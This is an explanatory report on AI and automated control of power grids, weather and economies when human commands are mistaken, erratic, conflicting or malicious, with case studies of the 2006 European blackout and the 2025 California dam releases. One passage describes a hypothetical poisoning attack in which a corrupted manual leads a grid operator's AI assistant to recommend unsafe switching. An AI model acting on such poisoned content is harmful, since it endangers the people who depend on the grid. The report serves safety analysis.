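# AI control of weather, power grids and economies under erratic human commands

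## What giving a system control means and how commands go wrong

AI could one day run systems that whole countries depend on, such as a national power grid, a weather modification programme, or an economy's interest rates and taxes. People would still set the AI's goals, and people make mistakes, change their minds and disagree with one another. Whether the system would then break down depends partly on the AI, but also on how quickly the grid, atmosphere or economy responds to an order, who may give orders, and which limits no order can remove.

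No AI system yet runs a national grid, the weather or an economy, so the evidence comes from related cases, including a blackout, a political order to open dams, a trading error, a government's quarrel with its central bank, computer simulations and AI programs that run smaller plants. Control engineers use terms that apply to all of these, and a household thermostat can illustrate most of them.

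### The control loop

Suppose a person sets a thermostat to 20 °C. The setting is a command, an instruction from a person or institution that specifies what a system should do or what value it should aim for. The thermostat is the controller, which turns commands and measurements into actions. On a grid the controller may be a computer program, and in an economy it may be a central bank. The thermostat measures the room temperature, which is below 20 °C, and starts the boiler. The boiler warms the room, the next measurement is higher, and the loop repeats.

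The 20 °C is the set point, the value the controller is meant to hold. European grids have a set point of 50 hertz, or 50 cycles of alternating current per second, and many central banks aim for inflation of 2 per cent. Feedback control means measuring the result, comparing it with the set point and correcting the difference. If r is the set point and y the measurement, the error is e = r − y. A simple thermostat starts the boiler when e rises above half a degree and stops it when e falls below minus half a degree, so the room drifts between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. A timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning has no feedback, so it doesn't run the boiler for longer when an open window cools the room.

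Feedback corrects for disturbances such as open windows, but not for a wrong set point. A good controller therefore carries out a bad command efficiently. For example, a thermostat set to 30 °C will heat the house to 30 °C and hold it there despite draughts.

A controller also needs a picture of the thing it controls, which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to finding hazards in complex systems, calls a "process model." The handbook traces many unsafe actions to a mismatch between this model and reality. For example, a thermostat on a sunny wall registers a warm house even when the bedrooms are freezing. A system can also be both a controller and a controlled process, as when an aircraft's automation takes commands from the pilots and sends commands to the brakes and engines. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere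 and colleagues, 2025) applies this analysis to systems that contain AI. It points out that an AI component may work exactly as its developers trained it to and still bring the whole system into a dangerous state.

Every such system has operating limits, the range of conditions within which it can run without damage or collapse. A boiler must keep its water below a certain temperature and pressure. Designers protect that range in several ways:

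- A hard limit is one that the person giving the command cannot override. The boiler's overheating switch cuts the burner whatever the dial shows.
- A soft limit warns or resists, and the person can push past it. A smart thermostat may ask for confirmation before it accepts 28 °C.
- A rate limit caps how fast a command may change the system, for instance by letting the water warm by only a few degrees a minute.

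In an override, a person or authority replaces the controller's decision with their own, as when someone switches the boiler off at the wall. A fallback is the safe mode or simpler controller that takes over when the main one fails or someone switches it off. Many heating systems have a basic thermostat that keeps the pipes above freezing if the smart thermostat loses its connection.

How firm a limit is depends on who is trying to change it. A tenant cannot adjust the overheating switch, but a heating engineer can, and the landlord can call the engineer. Similarly, a rule that binds a minister may not bind the parliament that wrote it.

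### Four kinds of bad command

A command is mistaken when the person giving it wants a good result but asks for something that will not produce it. For example, a visitor used to Fahrenheit might set a Celsius thermostat to 68. A hard limit would block that setting, because no house should reach 68 °C, but it would not catch someone typing 26 instead of 20.

Instructions in ordinary language leave more room for such errors. China Daily's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) describes a plant manager who told an energy management system that urgent orders were due the next afternoon, that production should come first, and that the batteries should charge in the morning, when power was cheaper. The system produced a complete schedule within seconds, with no coding. The instruction about the batteries combines an order with a forecast that power will be cheaper in the morning.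 If the forecast is wrong, following the instruction literally and serving its purpose require different schedules, and a person or the system has to choose between them.

An erratic command changes often or abruptly without a matching change in the facts. For example, a bather using a shower with a long pipe finds the water cold and turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, gets scalded and wrenches it back. Each turn makes sense to the bather, but the water takes time to travel through the pipe, so each correction responds to a temperature that is already out of date. Frequent change alone is weak evidence that commands are erratic. A grid operator who alters a power station's output every five minutes because demand keeps moving is giving good commands, and a controller that only counted changes would block them.

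Commands conflict when people with authority over the same system give instructions that cannot all be carried out. For example, two flatmates can both set the heating from an app, and one wants 18 °C while the other wants 23 °C. If the thermostat follows the most recent instruction, the set point jumps each time one of them overrides the other, so the commands are erratic even though each person's preference is steady.

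Leveson and Thomas write that a diagram of the control structure can expose flaws such as several controllers being able to send contradictory orders to one component, with nothing in the design to detect or settle the conflict. They do not conclude that a single chain of command is always better. It makes clearer who is responsible, but in an emergency it is slower than letting several operators stop a dangerous process directly.

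A malicious command is one meant to cause harm, such as when someone with a stolen password turns off the heating during a frost. The owner might send an identical command before a holiday, so the content of the command is little help in detecting malice. Protection has to come from checking the sender and from limits that apply to everyone.

An attacker may be able to cause an unsafe command without sending it. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in essential services (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant draws on manuals and incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of those documents, and the assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An authorised operator who is short of time accepts the recommendation in good faith and sends the order to the grid.

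### When an action becomes unsafe

Sorting commands by what is wrong with them leaves open what happens in the boiler, the brakes or the power line. STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from that end. It is the hazard-analysis method that the handbook teaches, and Thomas's teaching slides, *STPA Introduction* (2020), set out the four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

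1. The system needs the action and nobody gives it. A cook answers the door and no one turns off the hob under a pan of oil.
2. Someone gives the action when it does harm. A driver brakes hard on an icy bend.
3. The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. A camper opens the gas, spends two minutes looking for matches and then strikes one.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long. A bath tap runs until the water comes through the ceiling below.

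Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete. They divide the second into actions that are wrong in a given situation whatever their size, actions that are too weak or too strong, and actions that push in the wrong direction. They also insist that each entry name the situation. The same command to apply an aircraft's brakes is necessary after landing and dangerous during take-off.

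The list applies directly to obedience. A controller that carries out a harmful order commits the second error, one that refuses an order it should have followed commits the first, and one that waits for confirmation risks the third. Refusing by default is therefore not safe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience, noting that pilots must generally obey air traffic control but may disregard an instruction when the safety of the flight requires it.

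Erratic commands tend to produce the third and fourth errors. Each new command interrupts the previous action before it takes effect, or arrives while the system is still responding to the last one. Every command may be acceptable on its own, so a check applied to each one separately can pass them all.

STPA is a worst-case method. Engineers use it to list what they should prevent, including actions that existing safeguards would probably catch, but not to estimate how often any of them will happen. Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement with one controller, and they leave open whether the approach would work for AI systems more capable than people.

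### Speed, reversal and hidden harm

The same bad command can do little harm in one system and be ruinous in another, depending largely on how fast and how much it changes the system, whether people can undo it, and how long the harm goes unnoticed.

Speed has a simple mathematical side. Take a room whose temperature y follows the set point r with a lag τ, so that dy/dt = (r − y)/τ. If someone moves the set point smoothly up and down with period P, the room swings by only a fraction of that movement:

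fraction = 1 / √(1 + (2πτ/P)²)

Suppose a room takes about an hour to respond to its thermostat, and the set point moves back and forth between 18 and 22 °C. If each cycle takes 20 minutes, only about 0.05 of the change reaches the room, and its temperature moves a tenth of a degree either side of 20 °C. If each cycle takes a day, the fraction is about 0.97, and the room follows the set point almost all the way. A slow system therefore smooths out rapid changes in commands, though the boiler may wear out from responding to them. The danger comes from commands that last long enough to take effect. Some systems also have a natural rhythm, like a playground swing, and small pushes at the right interval add up. Power grids can behave this way, so their natural rhythms need checking as well as how slowly they respond.

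Reversing a command does not always undo its effects. Resetting a thermostat can cool an overheated room within hours, but it does not repair a pipe that froze and burst. If the pipe leaks behind a wall, the owner may keep giving the same command for weeks because nothing on the thermostat looks wrong. Delayed evidence of harm makes further bad commands more likely, as when someone keeps turning up a shower that is slow to warm.

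| System | How fast and far a bad command acts | Whether people can undo it | How long harm can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Seconds; a local failure can spread across a network | Mostly: restoring supply takes hours or days, replacing damaged equipment longer | Usually seconds to minutes |
| Weather | Days; a storm or a region | No: nobody can recall rain that has fallen | Days, or for good, since nobody sees the weather that would have come otherwise |
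| Economy | Months to years; a whole country | Partly and slowly: lost firms and lost trust outlast the correction | Months to years |

These figures are typical, but there are many exceptions. Financial markets can fall in minutes, and a weakness in a power grid can go unnoticed for years until a hot afternoon exposes it.

How much a human supervisor can help also depends on these timescales. Data centres can change their demand for electricity sharply within tens of milliseconds, according to an announcement by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published on AZoM. Todd Hay, an engineer there, says that people cannot work at that speed and need automated tools. Protection on a grid therefore has to be in place before a bad command arrives. In an economy there is time to deliberate, but it is hard to tell that anything has gone wrong.

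### What AI controls in late 2026

An advisory AI program produces a forecast or recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. A program with direct control adjusts the equipment without a person approving each step. In a common arrangement between these two, people set limits and the program acts freely within them.

Most documented uses of AI on power grids are advisory. In its August 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the Texas grid operator ERCOT described machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for its staff. Wilden (2026) reported in October, in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that American utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to repair first. Uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, hold back wider use. *Empowering the Grid*, in the trade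 magazine POWER, cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives in which 96 per cent called AI a strategic focus and 42 per cent were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it.

In July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI projects, including several that would bring AI closer to controlling power grids. One, led by the manufacturer Siemens Energy, will look for ways to relieve congested power lines by switching parts of the network on and off. The project's software will rank the safe options, and operators will review any recommendation before acting on it, POWER reported. Nearly all the awards fund a first phase that tests whether an idea works.

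China has announced the broadest role for AI. In July 2026 the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company started an AI platform at a 10-gigawatt complex of dams, wind farms and solar plants in Sichuan. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that the platform handles forecasting, dispatch (scheduling how much each plant generates), monitoring and market trading. A company official told the state news agency that estimating the water flowing into the reservoirs and drawing up a plan now takes about ten minutes instead of one to two hours, and that the inflow forecasts are around 5 per cent more accurate. These planning benefits do not establish that the platform operates the turbines without staff approval. The grid company in the new city of Xiong'an has also developed an AI-based dispatching system, and People's Daily's *China's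 Xiong'an New Area develops AI-based smart grid dispatching system* showed staff at work in the dispatch centre in March 2026.

Direct control is more common at the edge of the grid, where a single error does less damage. AI programs run the cooling plants of some data centres. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, that software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent.

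Virtual power plants work in a similar way. They pool many small devices, such as car batteries, so that a grid can draw on them together. A supervisor in Sichuan told Xinhua that AI will schedule the charging and discharging of connected cars within the range and battery level that their owners set. Those settings act as operating limits. At the end of June 2026, Chinese virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.428 gigawatts, though this is their total capacity, not the share that AI schedules. Many small controllers can still add up to a large one, and when RAND researchers simulated a grid, its performance began to slip as more of its operators used AI.

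Regulators do not fully know how utilities use AI. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), which lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked for a similar review in October. His office knew that the state's utilities used AI, but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Claims that AI has little authority over American grids should allow for this incomplete knowledge.

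An operator who signs off on every recommendation has in practice handed the decisions to the system. Thapa and colleagues count such over-reliance among the ways people lose effective control. As a remedy, they propose "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, human approval for consequential steps, and a way to roll back the system's actions.

AI has no direct control over the weather, because nobody can steer a storm. Forecasting centres run machine-learning models alongside physics-based ones, and the forecasts influence decisions by people such as reservoir and airport managers. AI's role in economic policy is also advisory. Central bank staff use machine learning to analyse data, but committees of people still vote on interest rates and legislatures still pass budgets. In financial markets, trading programs buy and sell on their own within limits set by their firms.

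## The European blackout of 2006, which began with a changed switching time

On the evening of 4 November 2006, a German grid operator switched off a power line so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. About half an hour later, continental Europe's grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. UCTE, then the association of the region's grid operators, ranked the event in its *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* as the most severe in its history by the number of operators involved and the size of the frequency deviation. UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* rules out extreme weather and technical failure as causes.

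The operator had switched off the same line several times before to let ships pass. This time the shipyard asked for the switch-off three hours earlier than planned, and the operator went ahead without calculating whether the grid could cope without the line at the new hour.

### Why supply and demand must match every second

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations have to generate power at the moment customers use it. If generation falls short, the missing energy comes at first from the heavy, spinning turbines and generators, which slow down as they give it up. Their speed is tied to the grid's frequency, so the frequency falls too. A surplus of generation speeds them up and raises the frequency.

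The frequency starts to change at this rate:

rate of change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

- f0 is the normal frequency, 50 hertz in Europe.
- ΔP is the imbalance, generation minus demand. It is negative in a shortage, so the frequency falls.
- S is the total rated power of the generators running on the grid.
- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the power S.

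H × S is therefore the stored energy. The factor of 2 appears because that energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a 1 per cent drop in speed releases about 2 per cent of it.

If a 300 GW system with an H of 5 seconds loses 3 GW of generation, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 5 × 300), or 0.05 Hz per second. At that rate, it would drop to 49.5 Hz in ten seconds. The same loss on a grid a tenth of the size would make the frequency fall ten times as fast, which is one reason a grid that breaks into pieces is in danger.

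Normally the frequency barely moves, because some power stations hold capacity in reserve and automatically raise their output when the frequency drops. UCTE's standards for these reserves covered deviations of up to 0.18 Hz. Large power stations have to stay connected between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. Outside that range they may disconnect to protect themselves, and each disconnection during a shortage makes it worse.

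### The N-1 rule

A grid with enough generation can still fail if too much power flows through one line. Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so operators cannot send it down a chosen route. When one line goes out of service, the power it was carrying shifts immediately to the others.

Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, under which the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, must not overload the rest. For example, three equal lines between two cities might each be rated at 1,000 MW and carry 600 MW. This satisfies the rule, because if one line fails, the other two carry 900 MW each. If an operator switches one line out for maintenance, the remaining two also carry 900 MW each, and no meter shows an overload. But if another line then trips (disconnects automatically), the last one must carry 1,800 MW, and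 its protection will disconnect it too.

A calculation of present flows would show no problem in this grid. An N-1 calculation removes each element from a computer model in turn and recalculates the flows, so it would reveal the problem before the operator switched anything. The operator could still do the maintenance safely by first reducing the total flow to 1,000 MW, since one line could then carry all of it.

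### From the shipyard's request to the first trip

On 18 September the Meyerwerft shipyard asked E.ON Netz, the operator of the local high-voltage grid, to disconnect a double line across the river Ems at 01:00 on 5 November. This would let a new ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, pass under the line on its way to the North Sea. E.ON analysed the effect, gave provisional approval on 27 October and told its neighbours, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, of the plan. RWE's and TenneT's own N-1 calculations showed that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. E.ON and TenneT also agreed to cut the capacity for cross-border trade between them by 350 MW from midnight to 06:00.

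Around noon on 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the disconnection forward to 22:00 the next evening, and E.ON provisionally agreed. UCTE gives two accounts of what E.ON checked. In one, a new analysis showed no breach of the N-1 rule, and in the other, E.ON thought such an analysis unnecessary and only estimated the flows from experience. E.ON did not tell RWE or TenneT of the change, and it left the outage out of the forecast it sent to all the other operators on the evening of 3 November. Those two operators learned of the new time at 19:00 on 4 November. By then it was too late to reduce trade for the new hours, because the capacity was firm under the auction rules.

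The shipyard was asking for the same switching as before, but the grid would be in a different state at the new time. The earlier checks covered the early hours of 5 November, when there would be less trade between Germany and the Netherlands. The *STPA Handbook* requires engineers to judge each action in a named situation, so the new time needed its own check.

At 21:29 E.ON calculated the flows and found no line over its limit. It did not calculate whether the grid could then withstand the failure of another line, as the N-1 rule required. Its staff assumed from experience that it could. A minute later RWE ran an N-1 calculation with the Ems line out of service, and its own grid passed. UCTE had no rule about how much of a neighbour's grid such a calculation should cover, and RWE's left out possible failures on E.ON's side.

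E.ON switched off the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39, and more than 600 MW moved onto a line between E.ON's substation at Landesbergen and RWE's at Wehrendorf. The protection at Landesbergen was set to disconnect this line at 3,000 amperes, and the protection at Wehrendorf at 2,100. E.ON said its dispatchers did not know the Wehrendorf setting. RWE replied that it had supplied the figure, most recently in September 2003. RWE also phoned E.ON at 21:41 with a safety limit of 1,795 amperes, and gave the protection settings in one of several calls over the next eleven minutes.

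E.ON saw no need to act at once, because its rules let a line exceed its alarm value by up to 25 per cent for a short time. Then traders' schedules and power station output changed around 22:00, as they usually did on the hour, and the flow on the Wehrendorf line rose by about 130 MW in eight minutes. At 22:08 RWE called to demand urgent action.

E.ON's dispatchers decided to connect two busbars, the heavy conductors that join a substation's lines, at Landesbergen. More connections usually spread power more evenly, and the dispatchers expected the current on the Wehrendorf line to fall by about 80 amperes. They ran no simulation and did not consult RWE. They made the connection at 22:10:11. The current rose by 67 amperes, according to UCTE's later simulation, and two seconds later the protection equipment at Wehrendorf disconnected the line.

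German law had encouraged this choice by requiring operators to try free measures, such as rearranging connections, before paying power stations to change their output. Changing output takes at least 15 minutes, so it was too late to do that by the time E.ON accepted that it had an emergency.

### Three grids in fifteen seconds

When a line tripped, its power shifted to other lines, which then overloaded and tripped too. The failures spread south through Germany and into Austria, Hungary and Croatia. By 22:10:28, fifteen seconds after the first trip, the grid was splitting into three areas.

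| Area | Generation just before the split | Imbalance after it | Furthest frequency from 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, from Portugal to western Germany | 182,700 MW | 8,940 MW short | about 49 Hz |
| North-east, including eastern Germany and Poland | 62,300 MW | more than 10,000 MW too much | about 51.4 Hz |
| South-east, including Romania and Greece | 29,100 MW | about 770 MW short | about 49.7 Hz |

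In the western area the frequency fell by up to 0.15 Hz per second. The formula gives about 0.24 if H is 5 seconds and S equals the area's output at the time. The real figure should be lower because generators rarely run at full rating, so S is larger than their output, and because reserves and customers' equipment slow the fall. The reserves came to about 2,050 MW, less than a quarter of the power the area had lost.

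Automatic load shedding stopped the fall in frequency. Relays in the local distribution networks measure the frequency and cut off a block of customers when it drops below a threshold, without waiting for an order. UCTE's handbook called for cuts of 10 to 20 per cent of demand from 49 Hz, with further steps as the frequency fell. France had set its relays to cut 20 per cent at each of 49.0, 48.5, 48.0 and 47.5 Hz. Many countries disconnected the pumps at their storage reservoirs first, at around 49.5 Hz. On 4 November the western countries shed about 17,000 MW of customer demand and 1,600 MW of pumps.

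They had to shed roughly twice the original shortage because about 10,900 MW of generation also disconnected. Much of it came from small wind farms and combined heat and power plants, which had looser standards than large power stations and were allowed to disconnect at 49.5 Hz. The Netherlands cut 3 per cent of its demand and Portugal 19 per cent, partly because countries had set their relays differently and partly because the frequency stayed so close to 49 Hz that less accurate relays did not react.

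In the north-east, wind farms disconnected because the frequency was too high, which helped to lower it. A few minutes later they reconnected automatically, while the area still had too much power. Polish and Czech operators had to reduce output from their own power stations to make room for the wind power, and lines near their borders with Germany reached 120 to 140 per cent of their limits. UCTE considered a further split of the grid a real danger.

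The frequency in the west returned to normal by about 22:25, after operators started almost all their remaining reserves. Rejoining the areas took longer. E.ON's switching equipment tested each attempt against preset limits, including a maximum frequency difference of 0.5 Hz. Several attempts with differences of about 0.3 Hz passed the test, but the lines tripped again within seconds. At 22:47 an attempt on a shorter line held. The south-east rejoined two minutes later, and supply was back to normal everywhere in less than two hours.

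Most operators did not learn until the next day that the grid had split into three. Some local distribution companies reconnected customers while the frequency was still low, which slowed the recovery. UCTE nevertheless defended letting each operator act on its own, arguing that the north-east had little time for consultation. *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), by the European energy regulators' group ERGEG, acknowledged the advantages of this approach but asked for a study of whether somewhat more central control would work better.

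### What an automatic check would have caught

E.ON had no software that automatically tested its grid against the N-1 rule. A command filter, which alters or blocks commands to keep a system within its operating limits, could have done this. Before each switching action, it would have run the command through a model of the grid and blocked it if the result broke the rule. Researchers now put similar software between an AI agent and a simulated grid.

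With complete data, the filter would have blocked the switch-off of the Ems line. UCTE's investigators simulated the switch-off using a snapshot of the whole European grid from 21:30. They found that if either of two other lines had then failed, the current on the Wehrendorf line would have exceeded 2,100 amperes, tripping it immediately. ERGEG also concluded that an N-1 calculation could have shown the switch-off was not feasible.

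A filter using the figures E.ON's dispatchers had would have been less certain to refuse the command. The dispatchers believed that the line would trip at 3,000 amperes, and E.ON's rules accepted 2,550 for up to an hour, so the filter could have accepted a current that was certain to trip the line at the other end. It might still have refused the command because, according to UCTE, a single failure elsewhere on E.ON's grid would in some cases have overloaded a parallel circuit by more than the permitted 25 per cent. RWE's experience that evening shows that a check could wrongly approve the command. RWE ran a proper N-1 calculation on the right switching action, but left out the part of the grid where the failures that mattered were.

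The forecast that E.ON sent on 3 November would have misled a filter in the same way. Any operator that used it to plan for 22:00 the next day would have tested a grid with the Ems line still in service.

A simulation of the connection at Landesbergen would have shown the current rising instead of falling. But a filter that only compared the result with E.ON's limits could still have allowed the connection, because the line tripped at 2,120 amperes, well below what E.ON thought safe. To catch the mistake, the filter would also have had to compare the result with what the dispatchers were trying to achieve.

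Refusing the connection would not have saved the grid for long either. Subtracting the simulated rise from the current at the trip gives a flow about 50 amperes below the line's limit before the connection. If the flow had kept growing as it had since 22:02, it would have reached that limit in two or three minutes. UCTE did not call the connection a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure.

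The better opportunity came in the half-hour after E.ON switched off the Ems line, when alarms were sounding and power stations still had time to change their output. ERGEG thought there was even time to switch the line back on. But E.ON gave no command in that period. In STPA's terms, the error was a missing action, so a filter that only examined commands could not have caught it. Catching it requires software that tests the grid continuously and raises an alarm, or acts, when the grid is no longer secure.

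### The rules that followed

In its final report, UCTE recommended such continuous testing, linked to the operators' alarms. It also wanted operators to account for possible failures on neighbouring grids, simulate their emergency measures in advance, train together and share a live picture of the whole network. It asked that small generators meet the same standards as large ones during disturbances.

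ERGEG, the European energy regulators' group, doubted that voluntary improvement would be enough. UCTE's handbook bound its members by contract but lacked the force of law, and the regulators complained that Europe had not properly dealt with similar problems after Italy's 2003 blackout. They called for legally binding European rules.

A 2017 European Commission regulation on how operators run their transmission systems requires them to include relevant failures on neighbouring grids in their security calculations. It also provides for expert panels to investigate major incidents, as *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by UCTE's successor ENTSO-E, describes. A 2019 regulation gave Regional Coordination Centres, which each support operators in several countries, a part in investigating large incidents, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

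### Corrective actions in the Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had a different mechanism, but it too followed attempts to make the grid safer. That morning, power began to swing between distant parts of the European grid. Operators reduced the flow between France and Spain, changed the settings of a cable link and connected more lines in southern Spain, S&P Global reported. The swings died down, but the lines were now more lightly loaded, which pushes the voltage up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists this lower loading among the factors behind the blackout. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, because the voltage had dropped too far during the swings. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor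 capacity was in service. Within a minute, generators began to disconnect because the voltage was too high, and each loss raised it further. Automatic load shedding, which had saved western Europe in 2006, started but could not stop the collapse, because it is designed for a shortage of power rather than excess voltage. The panel found no single cause. The voltage was still within its permitted range after the swings had died down, so the corrective measures alone do not explain the blackout.

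## The California dam releases of January 2025

At the end of January 2025, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which runs many of the country's flood-control dams, released about 2.5 billion gallons of water from two reservoirs in California's San Joaquin Valley. President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to get more water to Southern California, where wildfires had burned parts of Los Angeles. None of the water went to Los Angeles. The Corps knew before it opened the gates that it could not deliver the water directly to Southern California, so better information alone would not have prevented the release. The German dispatchers in 2006, by contrast, did not know that their switching was unsafe.

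### How the order reached the dams

On 24 January, Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Emergency Measures To Provide Water Resources in California and Improve Disaster Response* (2025). He told six cabinet members, including the Secretary of Defense, to take all measures "consistent with all applicable authorities" to ensure adequate water in Southern California. He separately told the Interior and Commerce secretaries to override activities that hindered efforts to "maximize water deliveries." He did not name any dams. The order dealt mainly with the Central Valley Project, a federal network of dams and canals that does not include the two dams the Corps opened, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Executive Order on California Water Resources* (2025).

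Colonel Chad Caldwell, who commanded the Corps' Sacramento District, set down what happened next in a memo dated 3 February. The Los Angeles Times' *Water officials knew that opening dams to meet Trump’s wishes was ill-advised* gives this timeline from it:

- On 29 January the district received the task of reviewing its legal authorities and its water levels. Staff found water available in Lake Kaweah and Success Lake, but noted that it "could not be delivered to Southern California directly."
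- On 30 January, in conversation with the Corps' commanding general, William Graham, and the regional division commander, James Handura, Caldwell received the task of releasing it. At about 3:30 p.m. he phoned the heads of California's water department and of the regional office of the federal Bureau of Reclamation. Both told him that they needed more time and probably could not use the water. The Corps began opening the gates that evening.
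- On 31 January, after more talks with local water managers, the Corps reduced the flow from both dams.
- On 2 February a superior told Caldwell's team to return the flows to their normal low levels.

To send the water south, the state would have had to pump it through a rarely used connection to its own aqueducts. Otherwise, Caldwell wrote, it would stay in the Tulare Lake Basin, a farming region. He also wrote that the purpose of the release was to satisfy the president's order, according to Washington Post excerpts in Edhat's *Army Corps knew Trump order would waste California water, memo shows*.

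Trump's goal was enough water in Southern California, but by the time the command reached Caldwell it had become an instruction to release water. He could carry that out in full without bringing the goal any closer. The officials counted the water leaving the dams, whereas a feedback controller would have measured how much arrived in Los Angeles.

Measured by the water released, the operation looked like a success. The flow into the Kaweah River from Terminus Dam rose from 57 cubic feet per second to more than 1,500, and the flow into the Tule River from Schafer Dam, at Success Lake, rose from 105 to 990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Acting on Trump’s order, federal officials opened up two California dams*. On 31 January Trump posted a photo of the water and wrote that the dams would release 1.6 billion gallons that day and 5.2 billion over three days. Those flows would deliver 1.6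 billion gallons in 24 hours, but the Corps cut them the same day. Caldwell put the total released at about 2.5 billion gallons, and other estimates are slightly lower.

### An hour's notice

The Corps originally planned to release four times as much water as it eventually did. Henry reported in *Trump’s emergency water order responsible for water dump from Tulare County lakes* that local managers had about an hour's warning that the Corps would release water at "channel capacity," the most that the rivers can carry. Lake Kaweah was to lose 27,000 acre-feet and Success Lake 4,923, a total of about 10.4 billion gallons (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons).

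A river can carry its full capacity only if the channel is clear. In January, irrigation districts still had boards in their canals to divert water into ditches, farmers had equipment near the banks, and homeless people were camping in the riverbeds. In *'Frustrated' and 'confused'*, Tom Barcellos, a farmer and president of the Lower Tule River Irrigation District, told Hampton that a sudden release with the boards in place would have burst the banks. He spent the evening stationing excavators along the Tule in case debris blocked it. In *Trump says he opened California’s water*, Victor Hernandez, who oversees water management on the Kaweah, told von Kaenel and Snider (2025) that local authorities rushed to move equipment and warn farms.

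Many of the managers were at a conference in Reno when the Corps called. They spent the afternoon phoning officials in Sacramento and Washington, according to SJV Water's *Water managers vent frustration over water dump from Tulare County lakes* (2025). By evening the Corps had agreed to keep the releases below a third of channel capacity. Aaron Fukuda, general manager of the Tulare Irrigation District, told Hampton that nobody knew which call had worked.

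These people had no formal power to stop the order, but they slowed it because carrying it out required their knowledge and took hours. They also had to reach someone who would listen, and an official who wants quick results may try to go around them. Earlier that month, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had pressed the acting head of the Bureau of Reclamation to open a large pumping system, then flew to California to try to do it themselves, according to The Independent's *Musk’s DOGE ‘whiz kids’ flew to California to try and release water*, which cited CNN.

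Local managers also limited the damage after the gates opened. They sent much of the water to basins where it could soak into the ground and refill aquifers, which is why Fukuda said it "wasn't wasted." Barcellos agreed that farmers had used it efficiently but would rather have had it in June or July. He estimated the loss at a couple of days of summer irrigation.

### The stated purpose and the objections

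Gene Pawlik, a Corps spokesman, said the releases were meant to provide water to fight the wildfires. The fires were almost fully contained by then, and Los Angeles water managers said they already had plenty of water for firefighting. Another spokesman, Tyler Stalker, said the releases were "within the capacity of the downstream waterways" and that the Corps was coordinating them with local officials. Caldwell told lawmakers that the Corps would keep the flows at safe levels. No source reports flooding from the reduced releases.

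The Corps did not give the two approaching storms as its reason for the release. Dam managers sometimes make room before heavy rain, so the storms might have justified releasing some water, but Hernandez told Henry that about an inch of precipitation was forecast and that there was no risk of flooding. Peter Gleick, a water scientist, also saw no sign that the storms explained the release.

Lawmakers from both parties questioned the releases. Republican members of Congress Vince Fong and David Valadao, their Democratic colleague Jim Costa, and Republican state legislator Alexandra Macedo asked the Corps why it was releasing water that farmers normally save for summer, and passed on their constituents' fears of flooding. In a letter of 1 February, Jared Huffman and Rick Larsen asked who had ordered the Corps to break its flood safety rules (House Natural Resources Committee Democrats, 2025).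 Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote that he was worried political leaders had overruled the Corps' engineers (Senator Schiff's office, 2025).

The president's local supporters were more forgiving. Fong did not comment on the release but told SJV Water he was glad Trump was engaged on California's water policy. Farmers told Hampton they still supported Trump's wider aim of sending more water to their region.

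### What the water control manual allowed

Each Corps reservoir has a water control manual that sets how much water to store and release in each season. Under *Water control management*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, its schedules normally limit the rate of release. A division commander approves the manual, and the Corps must hold a public meeting, with at least 30 days' notice, before changing the water control plan in it. A president therefore cannot easily change the plan quickly, but a release that the plan already permits requires no change.

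In winter, the Corps keeps part of each reservoir empty to catch floods. The normal winter limit for Lake Kaweah is 12,000 acre-feet, and on the morning of 30 January it held about 39,000. Irrigation districts can negotiate to store extra water in the flood space when the weather is dry, and Hernandez said that the Corps' guidelines allowed up to 72,000 acre-feet in conditions like that January's. Caldwell could therefore either keep or release the extra 27,000 acre-feet. He cited flood-control procedures as his authority, although the release had nothing to do with flooding. The Corps left two other lakes in the region alone because their water had not risen into the flood space.

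Besides flood control, the regulation requires the Corps to conserve as much water as possible, coordinate closely with local agencies and announce changes in releases as far ahead as it can. But these duties have no numerical threshold, so in practice they work as soft limits. Ann Willis of the conservation group American Rivers, who once worked for the Corps, was troubled that Corps officers did not feel free to delay the release until someone could use the water.

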